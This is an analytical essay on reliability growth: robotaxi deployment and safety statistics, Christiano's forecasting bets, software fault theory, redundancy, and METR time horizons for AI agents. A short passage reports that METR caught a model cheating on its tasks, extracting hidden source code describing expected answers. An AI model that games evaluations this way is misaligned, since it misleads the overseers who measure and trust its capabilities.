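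Driverless cars still rely on people. Karpathy told Patel that companies had moved the driver to "somewhere where you can't see them", meaning the remote centres whose staff help cars that get stuck, though he added that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Remote operators had intervened in five of the Tesla crashes in federal reports, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. The labour a robotaxi saves depends on how many cars each remote worker can look after, so a company with one worker for every two cars has replaced at most half its drivers.

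### Where the time went

Much of the time went into handling situations that are each rare. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows that one kind of situation can be hard to fix. The company began driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025 but paused them the following May because its cars had been driving into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles over the problem in June and resumed freeway rides in July. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the fixes had not fully worked. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic while debris was cleared. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in every other market as well (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless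 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. Federal regulators opened an investigation that month into a software fix meant to keep the cars from passing stopped school buses (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco thinks the cars can identify everything on a road and still miss the context. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon expects the ban to hurt most on trips to airports, a large part of the possible business. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes both.

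A developer also has to show that the car is safe, and for deaths this takes an enormous distance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had exactly that rate, *r*, the chance of their driving *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that their rate is no worse, the developer needs a distance so long that cars at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death:

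*n* = ln 20 / *r* = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, which means waiting for about 96 deaths, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly equal the distance in the first calculation, but they do not complete the test. At least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report on the company's record in Phoenix. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault. The RAND benchmark also covers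 every kind of road, and Waymo has changed its cars and software many times since 2019, so its early miles are weaker evidence about the cars now in service.

Less severe crashes are easier to study because they happen more often. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, the same formula requires only about 800,000 miles without one. Tesla's 3.11 million miles without an injury are enough to show that its rate is below about one per million miles. They are too few to show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's, which have a rate of 0.7, and they provide almost no evidence about deaths.

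The calculation also explains part of the slow start. A company needs a large fleet to collect the miles quickly, but regulators and the public want evidence of safety before they accept a large fleet. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads. In the spring of 2026 it was driving that far in less than three weeks.

Regulation probably explains less of the delay. Texas has had a law allowing driverless cars since 2017, but Waymo opened in Austin only in 2025 and in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in 2026. Permission is a bigger obstacle in some places. Waymo cannot serve Los Angeles International Airport, whose operator wants to finish a much-delayed passenger train first, and some officials in San Diego want more control over where the cars can go, according to *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles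 Times, 2026).

Cost has limited how many cars companies put on the road. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had so few because they did not pay for themselves. The company now has more than 4,000 cars, which average about 18 paid trips each per day. At that rate, a car that costs $150,000 more than an ordinary taxi and lasts five years adds about $4.60 to each trip's cost. An extra $50,000 would add about $1.50. Waymo raised $16 billion early in 2026, partly to buy more robotaxis, and in May it introduced a vehicle that is cheaper to deploy.

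The car also has to carry its own computer, because relying on a distant data centre for braking decisions would take too long. Tesla designed its 2019 computer to use less than 100 watts. At 100 watts, ten hours of driving would use 1 kilowatt-hour, or about 2% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer drawing ten times as much power would use 18% of the battery in the same time, and one drawing a hundred times as much would drain it in five and a half hours even with the car parked. Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger, but the makers of self-driving cars have had much less room to do that.

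Nobody can divide the years exactly among these causes, but the pace of expansion suggests that most of the time went into building one system reliable and affordable enough to copy. Waymo took eleven years to open in Phoenix and then more than five to reach its first six metropolitan areas, but it went from six to 15 in about nine months. Adapting the system to each new city seems to have been fairly quick.

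### Christiano's bets on ten cities

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet in early 2016 that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He offered even odds, and because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, he made about a dozen such bets. He lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline.

He gave a probability of 60% in April 2016, between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. Looking back in 2023, he thought he should have said 30% to 40% given the evidence he had in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since the technology and the rules were by then mature enough that the exact date depended on chance events such as the pandemic, which had hurt ride-hailing badly.

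Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas on 24 February 2026, when it took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, initially by invitation (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026). Anyone could hail a car in Miami and Orlando from April (Waymo, *Florida’s New Way to Ride*, 2026), in Nashville from June (Waymo, 2026) and in Dallas from 4 August (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). On 20 August, Houston became the tenth city without a waiting list. Christiano later specified that he meant ten of the 50 largest cities, which rules out Orlando. Waymo met that standard by 14 October, when it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone.

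| What counts | Ten cities reached by | Years after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Public riders, some by invitation | 24 February 2026 | about 2.6 |
| Anyone can hail a car | 20 August 2026 | about 3.1 |
| Anyone can, in ten of the 50 largest cities | 14 October 2026 | about 3.2 |

So what was forecast to take a little over seven years took about ten. Christiano's second forecast was much closer. In July 2023, he gave a median of two and a half years, or January 2026, for ten of the 50 largest cities. That was about nine months too early by the strictest row of the table.

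Some of the bets set a stricter condition. They required the service to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, counting days when bad weather stops the cars as days without coverage. A service that covered 55% of commutes and ran on 90% of days would fail, because its overall coverage would be just under 50%. His median estimate for when this condition would be met was January 2027. Waymo may well miss that date, because its freeway rides are suspended.

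Christiano's main lesson was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess from academic tests. He expected this to hold throughout machine learning. He also decided to give sceptics more weight, but only somewhat, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose somebody in 2016 had thought Christiano's 60% and a sceptic's 10% equally likely to be the right probability. The bet was 40% likely to fail if Christiano was right and 90% likely to fail if the sceptic was. After it failed, that person should have put 69% on the sceptic being right. Christiano's loss of a dozen bets doesn't change this figure, because they all concerned the same event.

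Christiano rejected two popular lessons. He disagreed that the whole field had been wildly overoptimistic, since most of the people he had asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving said it seemed crazy. He also saw no good reason to treat driving as an easy problem that AI should solve long before it can do an engineer's job, because evolution has made humans excellent at perceiving and reacting quickly, and what comes easily to us may be hard for a machine. The experience tempered his expectations for AI as a whole, but he still gave about a 30% chance that AI as useful as cheap simulations of human experts would exist by July 2033.

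### Is driving typical of other work?

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks used self-driving cars as a warning about AI forecasts in general. He listed Elon Musk's missed predictions, including one from 2015 that Teslas would be completely autonomous by 2017. Musk had just told investors that in 2020 there would be a million Teslas on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Brooks predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis at the end of 2020, and he was right.

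Brooks argued that an AI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive, so AGI cannot arrive before a car that drives itself anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long. A reader objected that Urmson also expected small deployments within five years. Brooks replied that these would be limited to certain areas, and that driving anywhere was still decades away.

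The first step is sound if AGI includes driving. But many people would also use the term for an AI that did virtually all cognitive work from a data centre, and such an AI might still be too big and too slow to control a car. The second step is weaker because Urmson was presumably estimating how long ordinary engineering and the gradual replacement of cars would take. If somebody built AGI in 2035, engineers could use it to finish self-driving, and his estimate would be too long. So anyone who expects AGI in 2035 has to disagree with Urmson, but his estimate alone gives them no reason to change their mind.

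A broader version of the warning is that the need for reliability will delay AI everywhere, as it did in cars. Christiano thought this relied too heavily on one example. Most driving is easy, and the skill lies largely in not failing during rare dangerous moments. Few jobs are like that. A software engineer can think for an hour, run tests and throw away a bad attempt, whereas a driver makes a long series of snap decisions that can't be undone.

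Karpathy disagrees about software engineering. He told Patel that mistakes in production software, which real customers depend on, can do serious harm, as they can in driving. One mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he considers the possible damage from software almost unbounded. Patel added that rare failures would occur sooner with coding agents than with drivers. If an agent made one catastrophic mistake in every seven years of work, a company running 1,000 copies around the clock would have one about every two and a half days.

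Christiano is talking about whether people can catch a mistake in time, and Karpathy about how much harm it does if they don't. Suppose an agent puts a serious fault into one of every 100 changes it makes to a program. If tests and reviewers catch 95% of these faults, one change in 2,000 reaches customers with a serious fault, a twentyfold improvement with the same agent. If the fault is a security hole that no test covers, reviewers may catch almost none, and the agent itself has to be nearly perfect. Driving is close to the second case. Software has many faults of both kinds, and Karpathy granted that mistakes in much casual programming don't do great harm.

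He also agreed with Patel that work done entirely on computers should change much faster than work that touches the physical world, since running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Driving is therefore a fair guide to jobs in which errors are serious and hard to catch, but a poor one to jobs in which somebody can check the work and redo it. AI research includes a lot of work that can be checked and redone, because a failed experiment usually wastes only some computer time.

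## Why each further reduction in failures can cost more

Experienced engineers disagree about how much work each further nine of reliability takes. Andrej Karpathy, who calls the process a "march of nines", told Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time still needs twice the work already done to reach 99.9%. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

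*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the handbook by the engineers who keep Google's services running, describes a steeper rise in cost. It says an improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more" than the one before. Part of the cost is spare machines that take over when others fail, and the rest is the time of engineers who could have been building new features. The factor of 100 can't apply to many nines in a row, because if the first nine cost $1,000, the fifth would cost $100 billion. It probably applies to particular jumps, such as moving a service from one data centre to several.

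### Why the rare faults come last

A nine takes repairs, and it also takes enough use or testing to discover what needs repairing. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), derived how these combine. Suppose a program contains *N* faults, that fault *i* causes a failure *r*ᵢ times an hour on average, and that programmers remove each fault the first time it shows itself. The chance that fault *i* stays hidden through *t* hours of use is e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*). If it is still there, it causes failures at the rate *r*ᵢ. The expected failure rate of the whole program after *t* hours is therefore

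λ(*t*) = Σ *r*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*)

A very frequent fault adds almost nothing to this sum because programmers have almost certainly removed it. A very rare fault adds little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The derivative of *r*e^(−*rt*) with respect to *r* is (1 − *rt*)e^(−*rt*), which is zero at *r* = 1/*t*, so the worst fault to have left after 1,000 hours is one that shows up about once every 1,000 hours. Its contribution is 1/(e*t*), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, so

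λ(*t*) ≤ *N*/(e*t*)

A program that started with 100 faults and has run for 1,000 hours should fail at most once every 27 hours on average, however common or rare its faults are.

The next table follows a program with five faults, each ten times rarer than the one above it. The entries are expected failures per million hours.

| Fault shows up once every | Untested | After 100 hours | After 1,000 hours | After 10,000 hours |
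|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 100,000 | 5 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 100 hours | 10,000 | 3,679 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 1,000 hours | 1,000 | 905 | 368 | under 1 |
| 10,000 hours | 100 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total, rounded | 110,000 | 4,700 | 470 | 46 |

From 100 hours onward, every tenfold increase in use cuts the failure rate about tenfold. Bishop and Bloomfield show that this holds generally when fault rates are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. If every tenfold range of rates contains 2.3*k* faults, the failure rate after *t* total hours of use and testing is *k*/*t*. Adding another nine of reliability, which means cutting the failure rate tenfold, then requires ten times the total hours so far.

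The formula also supports Karpathy. Each nine in the table requires programmers to remove about one more fault, so the repair work per nine stays the same and only the wait for the fault to appear grows. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) describes an experiment on a small program in which the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the line fitted to these figures, each repair cut failures about fourfold, so a nine took fewer than two repairs, but each successive fault took about four times as many test inputs to find.

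### How rare real faults are

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published records of how often individual faults in the company's large systems caused errors. About a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). A customer with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a particular fault of this kind, but a supplier with 10,000 machines running day and night would hear of it about twice a year.

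Most collections of fault reports cannot show this because they don't record how much people used the software. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) reports that Adams had this figure because IBM charged its customers by machine use. Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from a small number of frequent ones, which turned up early. He thought that once a product had been in use long enough, a typical customer did better to wait for a fault to cause trouble than to install every available fix, partly because fixes introduced new errors.

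The spread is plausibly this wide because a computer reaches a given line of a program only if a series of earlier decisions goes the right way, and the chances at each decision multiply. A line behind ten decisions that each go the right way one time in four runs about once in a million attempts. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that this produces a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. They measured how often each part of a 10,000-line space program ran and found a good fit. Estimates for operating systems from IBM and Stratus imply that even the middle two thirds of the faults differed in frequency by a factor of between 170 and 1,100.

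A bell curve is roughly flat near its peak, so the 1/*t* law is a fair approximation for part of a product's life. Earlier, while most faults are still too rare to have appeared, reliability improves more slowly than the law predicts. Later, when hardly any rarer faults remain, it improves faster. In the five-fault example, a million hours of use would almost certainly have exposed all five.

Littlewood and Strigini's own data seem to come from the slow early part. Testers of a military-style command and control system had logged 6,380 units of running time by the 40th failure, when the estimated average wait for the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had logged 74,364 units and the estimated wait was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. At that pace, cutting the failure rate tenfold, which adds a full nine of reliability,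 would take about 80 times as much testing, close to Google's hundredfold.

Telephone switches followed the theory more closely. A refined version of Bishop and Bloomfield's formula predicted the improvement from about one failure a day to about one a year, or two and a half nines, to within a factor of three. They set the number of faults at one and a half times the number already known, so this tests the shape of the curve more than anyone's ability to forecast it.

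### From exposure to years

Under the 1/*t* law, the time needed to add another nine of reliability depends on how fast exposure grows. Suppose a product reaches its current reliability after one year of use.

| Further nines | Total exposure needed | Year reached if use stays constant | Year reached if total exposure doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 7.6 |
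| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11.0 |

With exposure doubling every year, a tenfold increase takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years, and so does the tenfold increase after that. Engineers on a fast-growing product would therefore see the steady march Karpathy describes, in which each nine takes about the same time and the same number of repairs, even though it requires ten times as much driving or computing as the last. If exposure alone drove the improvement, gaining two or three nines in five years would have required exposure to grow between 2.5-fold and fourfold every year. Better methods presumably also contributed at Tesla. But a company whose product stopped gaining users could expect its progress to slow, however hard its engineers worked.

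The same amount of work can also take less time if more people, money or tools go into it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy expected AI to keep changing at about its past rate. Mowshowitz replied that the decade after 2025 would not resemble the one before it, because investment had become huge and AI was already speeding up AI research.

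The cost to a company also depends on who pays for the exposure. Tesla's customers buy and drive their own cars, so the company gets much of its exposure as a by-product. If a company has to pay for each hour of testing, its bill grows tenfold with each additional nine of reliability. Simulation can make those hours much cheaper, but only for failures that the simulator can reproduce and the testing software can recognize. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that fast computers had largely shifted the doubt from whether enough tests could be run to whether the equipment running them could be trusted.

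Each extra nine of reliability is worth less than the one before. In Google's example, a service earns $1 million and loses revenue in proportion to its failed requests, so going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. By the same calculation, the next nine is worth $90 and the one after that $9. If every nine cost $500, as it might on Karpathy's account, the company should buy only the first of these three. Users may not notice the difference, because their own internet connections fail on between 0.01% and 1% of requests. Google therefore treats a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. When it bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target than for its business products so that the site could change quickly. A product that has stayed at three nines for years may have stalled, or its owners may have had better uses for the money. Many more nines are worth paying for where a failure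 can kill someone, because preventing each failure is worth far more.

### What the 1/*t* law leaves out

The derivation assumes a fixed list of separate faults that programmers remove one at a time. A redesign can remove a whole class of faults at once, including ones nobody has found yet. For example, rewriting a program in a language that checks every use of memory removes many memory errors. In the formula *k*/*t*, eliminating half the faults at every level of rarity halves *k*, which improves reliability as much as doubling the product's total use to date. Eliminating 90% of them adds a nine immediately. Similarly, a new method, long-read sequencing, closed the last gaps in the human genome.

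A neural network has no list of separate faults. Training a driving system on more construction zones may correct many related mistakes at once or break something that used to work. The law is a reasonable starting point for such a system, but the evidence for it comes from ordinary programs.

Repairs to ordinary programs can go wrong too. Bishop and Bloomfield treat a bad repair as a new fault introduced on the day of the repair, so it makes little difference after enough further use. In one experiment with 31 known faults, a bad repair briefly pushed reliability far below the predicted level but then hardly affected the trend. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried about bad repairs in safety-critical systems, because there is no limit to how much worse a single one can make things. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair other than running the system for a long time afterwards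 without a failure.

Slow diagnosis adds to the delay. If engineers have to see a fault cause five failures before they can identify it, the bound on the failure rate is five times as high.

Operating experience also counts only for the kind of use it came from. The telephone switches sometimes became less reliable when engineers installed them at new sites with different equipment and calling patterns, even after years of service elsewhere. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones fits this pattern, since tens of millions of miles on city streets had given its cars little practice with such zones. A general-purpose system has many more kinds of use than a car, and Karpathy told Patel that software engineering alone has more "surface area" than driving.

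### Redundancy and checking

Engineers can also gain nines without finding any more faults, by arranging for one part to cover for another. Suppose three separately written programs each give a wrong answer on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the system goes with the majority. It fails only when at least two of them are wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3*p*²

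Three programs that are each right 99% of the time, and that fail independently, would be right 99.97% of the time by majority vote, a gain of one and a half nines. If each program failed on one input in a million, the majority would be wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. Miss rates also multiply when people check work. If one reviewer misses 5% of faults and a second reviewer independently misses 5% of those, one fault in 400 gets past both.

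Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for worn-out hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but much less so for mistakes in reasoning. Three copies of one program protect against a broken computer but not against a fault in the program, because every copy contains the fault. Separately written versions do better, though by less than the formula implies. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Other researchers later found similar results.

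Different versions can fail on the same inputs because different people make similar mistakes. Versions can also fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers have nothing in common. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each of three versions independently gets half of the hard inputs wrong and all the easy ones right. Each version is then right 99% of the time, as before. But on a hard input, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 50%. The majority is therefore wrong on 1% of all inputs, the same rate as a single version, so paying for three programs has not reduced failures.

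Tests may not reveal the problem until it is too late. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably include no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions failed independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

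### Showing that a system is reliable enough

A system can meet a very strict requirement long before anyone is able to show that it does. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A failure-free run is therefore evidence for only about an equally long failure-free run in the future. RAND's mileage figures for driverless cars follow from similar reasoning but use 95% confidence instead of even odds.

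For some systems, the tests required would be impractically long. Regulators ask that catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical systems occur less than once in a billion hours. This is sensible because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to have even odds that it would run for another billion without failing. Butler and Finelli consider a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of a program that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

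Extrapolating from earlier repairs does not make the test practical. Butler and Finelli extended the fitted line for their small program and found that the program would meet the same requirement after 23 repairs. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Other evidence adds less than one might hope. One example is a company's unbroken record of producing good systems with its methods. If an observer starts with no view of the methods and has seen them succeed *n* times out of *n*, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves a one in twelve chance of a system that falls short. Mathematical proof can settle whether a program matches its written specification, but not whether the specification is complete or describes the real aircraft accurately.

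People have still built extremely reliable systems. Bell's telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, better than 99.999% availability, until a large outage in January 1990. Bell could know this because very many switches had been in service for years. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini stressed that they had never set a single numerical limit for all software. How much reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the number of copies in use and the testing budget.

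They suggested that some systems could start with a less demanding requirement for their first years in service, which would make the choice an open political decision about acceptable risk. Those years of use would then provide the evidence that a system meets a stricter requirement. Developers would have to limit how much they changed the system during that time, because every change weakens the evidence from earlier hours of use.

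## How reliable AI agents are and how fast that improves

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Most of the evidence on how reliable agents are comes from METR's time horizons, which are based on how long tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates a task's length to the agent's chance of completing it. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates. They measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents typically finish the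 tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives it an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

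The newest figures are the least certain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

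Cheating is a newer problem. In its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating. By November, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The resulting report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

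An agent with a 50% success rate might have a 50% chance on every task, or it might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the rest. METR's results for GPT-5 were in between. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. This limits how much retrying helps. If a user can recognize a correct answer and gives the agent three attempts, a 50% chance on every task would mean that at least one attempt succeeds 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's mixture, assuming a 50% chance on the tasks with mixed results, that figure is 62.5%, and unlimited attempts could not raise it above 67%.

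### From 50% to 99%

Many jobs need far better odds than 50% or 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate longer odds from METR's figures. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, however far it has got. The 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀), so the horizon at success rate *p* is

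*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

For 99%, this is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The next table also shows how long each horizon would take to reach the 50% horizon's current length.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 19 months | 12 months |
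| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |

From 99% success onward, each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten, which takes about 3.3 doublings to make up. This delay is the same for every task length, because halving the agent's failure rate per minute doubles its horizon at every success rate. METR's original data fit this well, with horizons doubling every 212 days at 50% success and every 213 days at 80%.

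A task would have a constant failure rate if it were a chain of steps, each with its own chance of failure, and failing any step meant failing the task. Ord found that his curve, which has only one adjustable number, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two.

METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success is

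1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons together determine *b*. Putting 80% and 99% into the formula gives

*T*₅₀/*T*₉₉ = (*T*₅₀/*T*₈₀)^3.3

METR's first time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% reliability and about 63 minutes at 80%. Raising the ratio between them, 13.8, to the power 3.3 gives about 6,000, and dividing the 50% horizon by that number gives a 99% horizon of 9 seconds. Mythos Preview's ratio was only about 4, so the same formula divides its 50% horizon of 16 hours by 99, which gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. Taken literally, these results would mean that the 99% horizon grew more than sixtyfold in two months.

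In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord drops his earlier assumption of a constant failure rate and accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve that lets the rate change during the task. The chance of success is then 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*). Setting *k* = 1 gives the old model, while a *k* below 1 means the agent is most likely to fail early. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI model, and usually around 0.6. At that value, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability requires 5.5 doublings of the 50% horizon instead of 3.3.

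| Estimated 99% horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Declining failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | 45 seconds | 50 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 9 seconds | 10 minutes |

The logistic estimates differ so much because of results on the longest tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its ability. Success on very long tasks flattens the fitted curve, and a flatter curve implies more failures on very short tasks. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon were 55 hours and its 80% horizon were still 4 hours, the formula would put its 99% horizon at 33 seconds. The formula can therefore make an agent appear less reliable on ten-minute tasks because it did better on tasks lasting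 days.

All three curves extrapolate to much lower failure rates. Even the 80% horizon allows twenty times as many failures as a 99% horizon would. METR has some tasks that take people seconds or minutes, but far too few to measure a 99% horizon. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails at most 1% of the time takes about 300 different tasks of similar length without a failure, and METR has only 228 tasks of all lengths. METR cites both this shortage and the risk of broken tasks as reasons for not publishing 99% horizons. If 2% of the short tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98% on them.

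Hamilton's curve fits METR's data slightly less well than the logistic curve, but Ord slightly prefers it because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. For a typical model, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

The human results are another reason to distrust these tails. People succeeded at about half of METR's tasks that took around 1.5 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Hamilton's estimate of *k* for humans is about 0.37, which would give them a 99% horizon of 0.06 seconds. Either the curve is badly wrong for tasks that short, or people do useful paid work without being 99% reliable. Human success may fall slowly with task length partly because the curve combines people of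 different ability. Ord points out that a mixed group's success rate falls more slowly than a constant failure rate implies, even if each person's failure rate is constant.

### When another nine is worth more than the last

The model that makes 99% reliability look distant also implies that each additional nine of reliability is very valuable. Sinha and colleagues made this argument about tasks with many steps, using the earlier formula for how many steps an AI model gets right in a row.

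| Accuracy at each step | Steps completed at 50% success | Steps completed at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest task the agent can complete at a given success rate ten times as long. In Google's example of a web service, each additional nine of reliability was worth a tenth as much as the previous one, because requests were independent and a failure lost only that request. When an agent's task is a chain of steps, a failure also wastes the steps already completed.

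The value of higher reliability depends on whether someone can check the work along the way. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will get about 90% of 10-step batches right. If a person checks each batch and sends back the faulty ones, the agent does roughly 11% more work than a perfect one would. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would save most of that extra work, which is a modest gain if the agent is cheap. But it would also let the person check every 100 steps instead of every 10, with about 90% of batches still passing, which cuts the checking by nine tenths. The last nines of reliability are therefore most valuable where human attention is the main expense, or where nobody can judge the work until it is finished.

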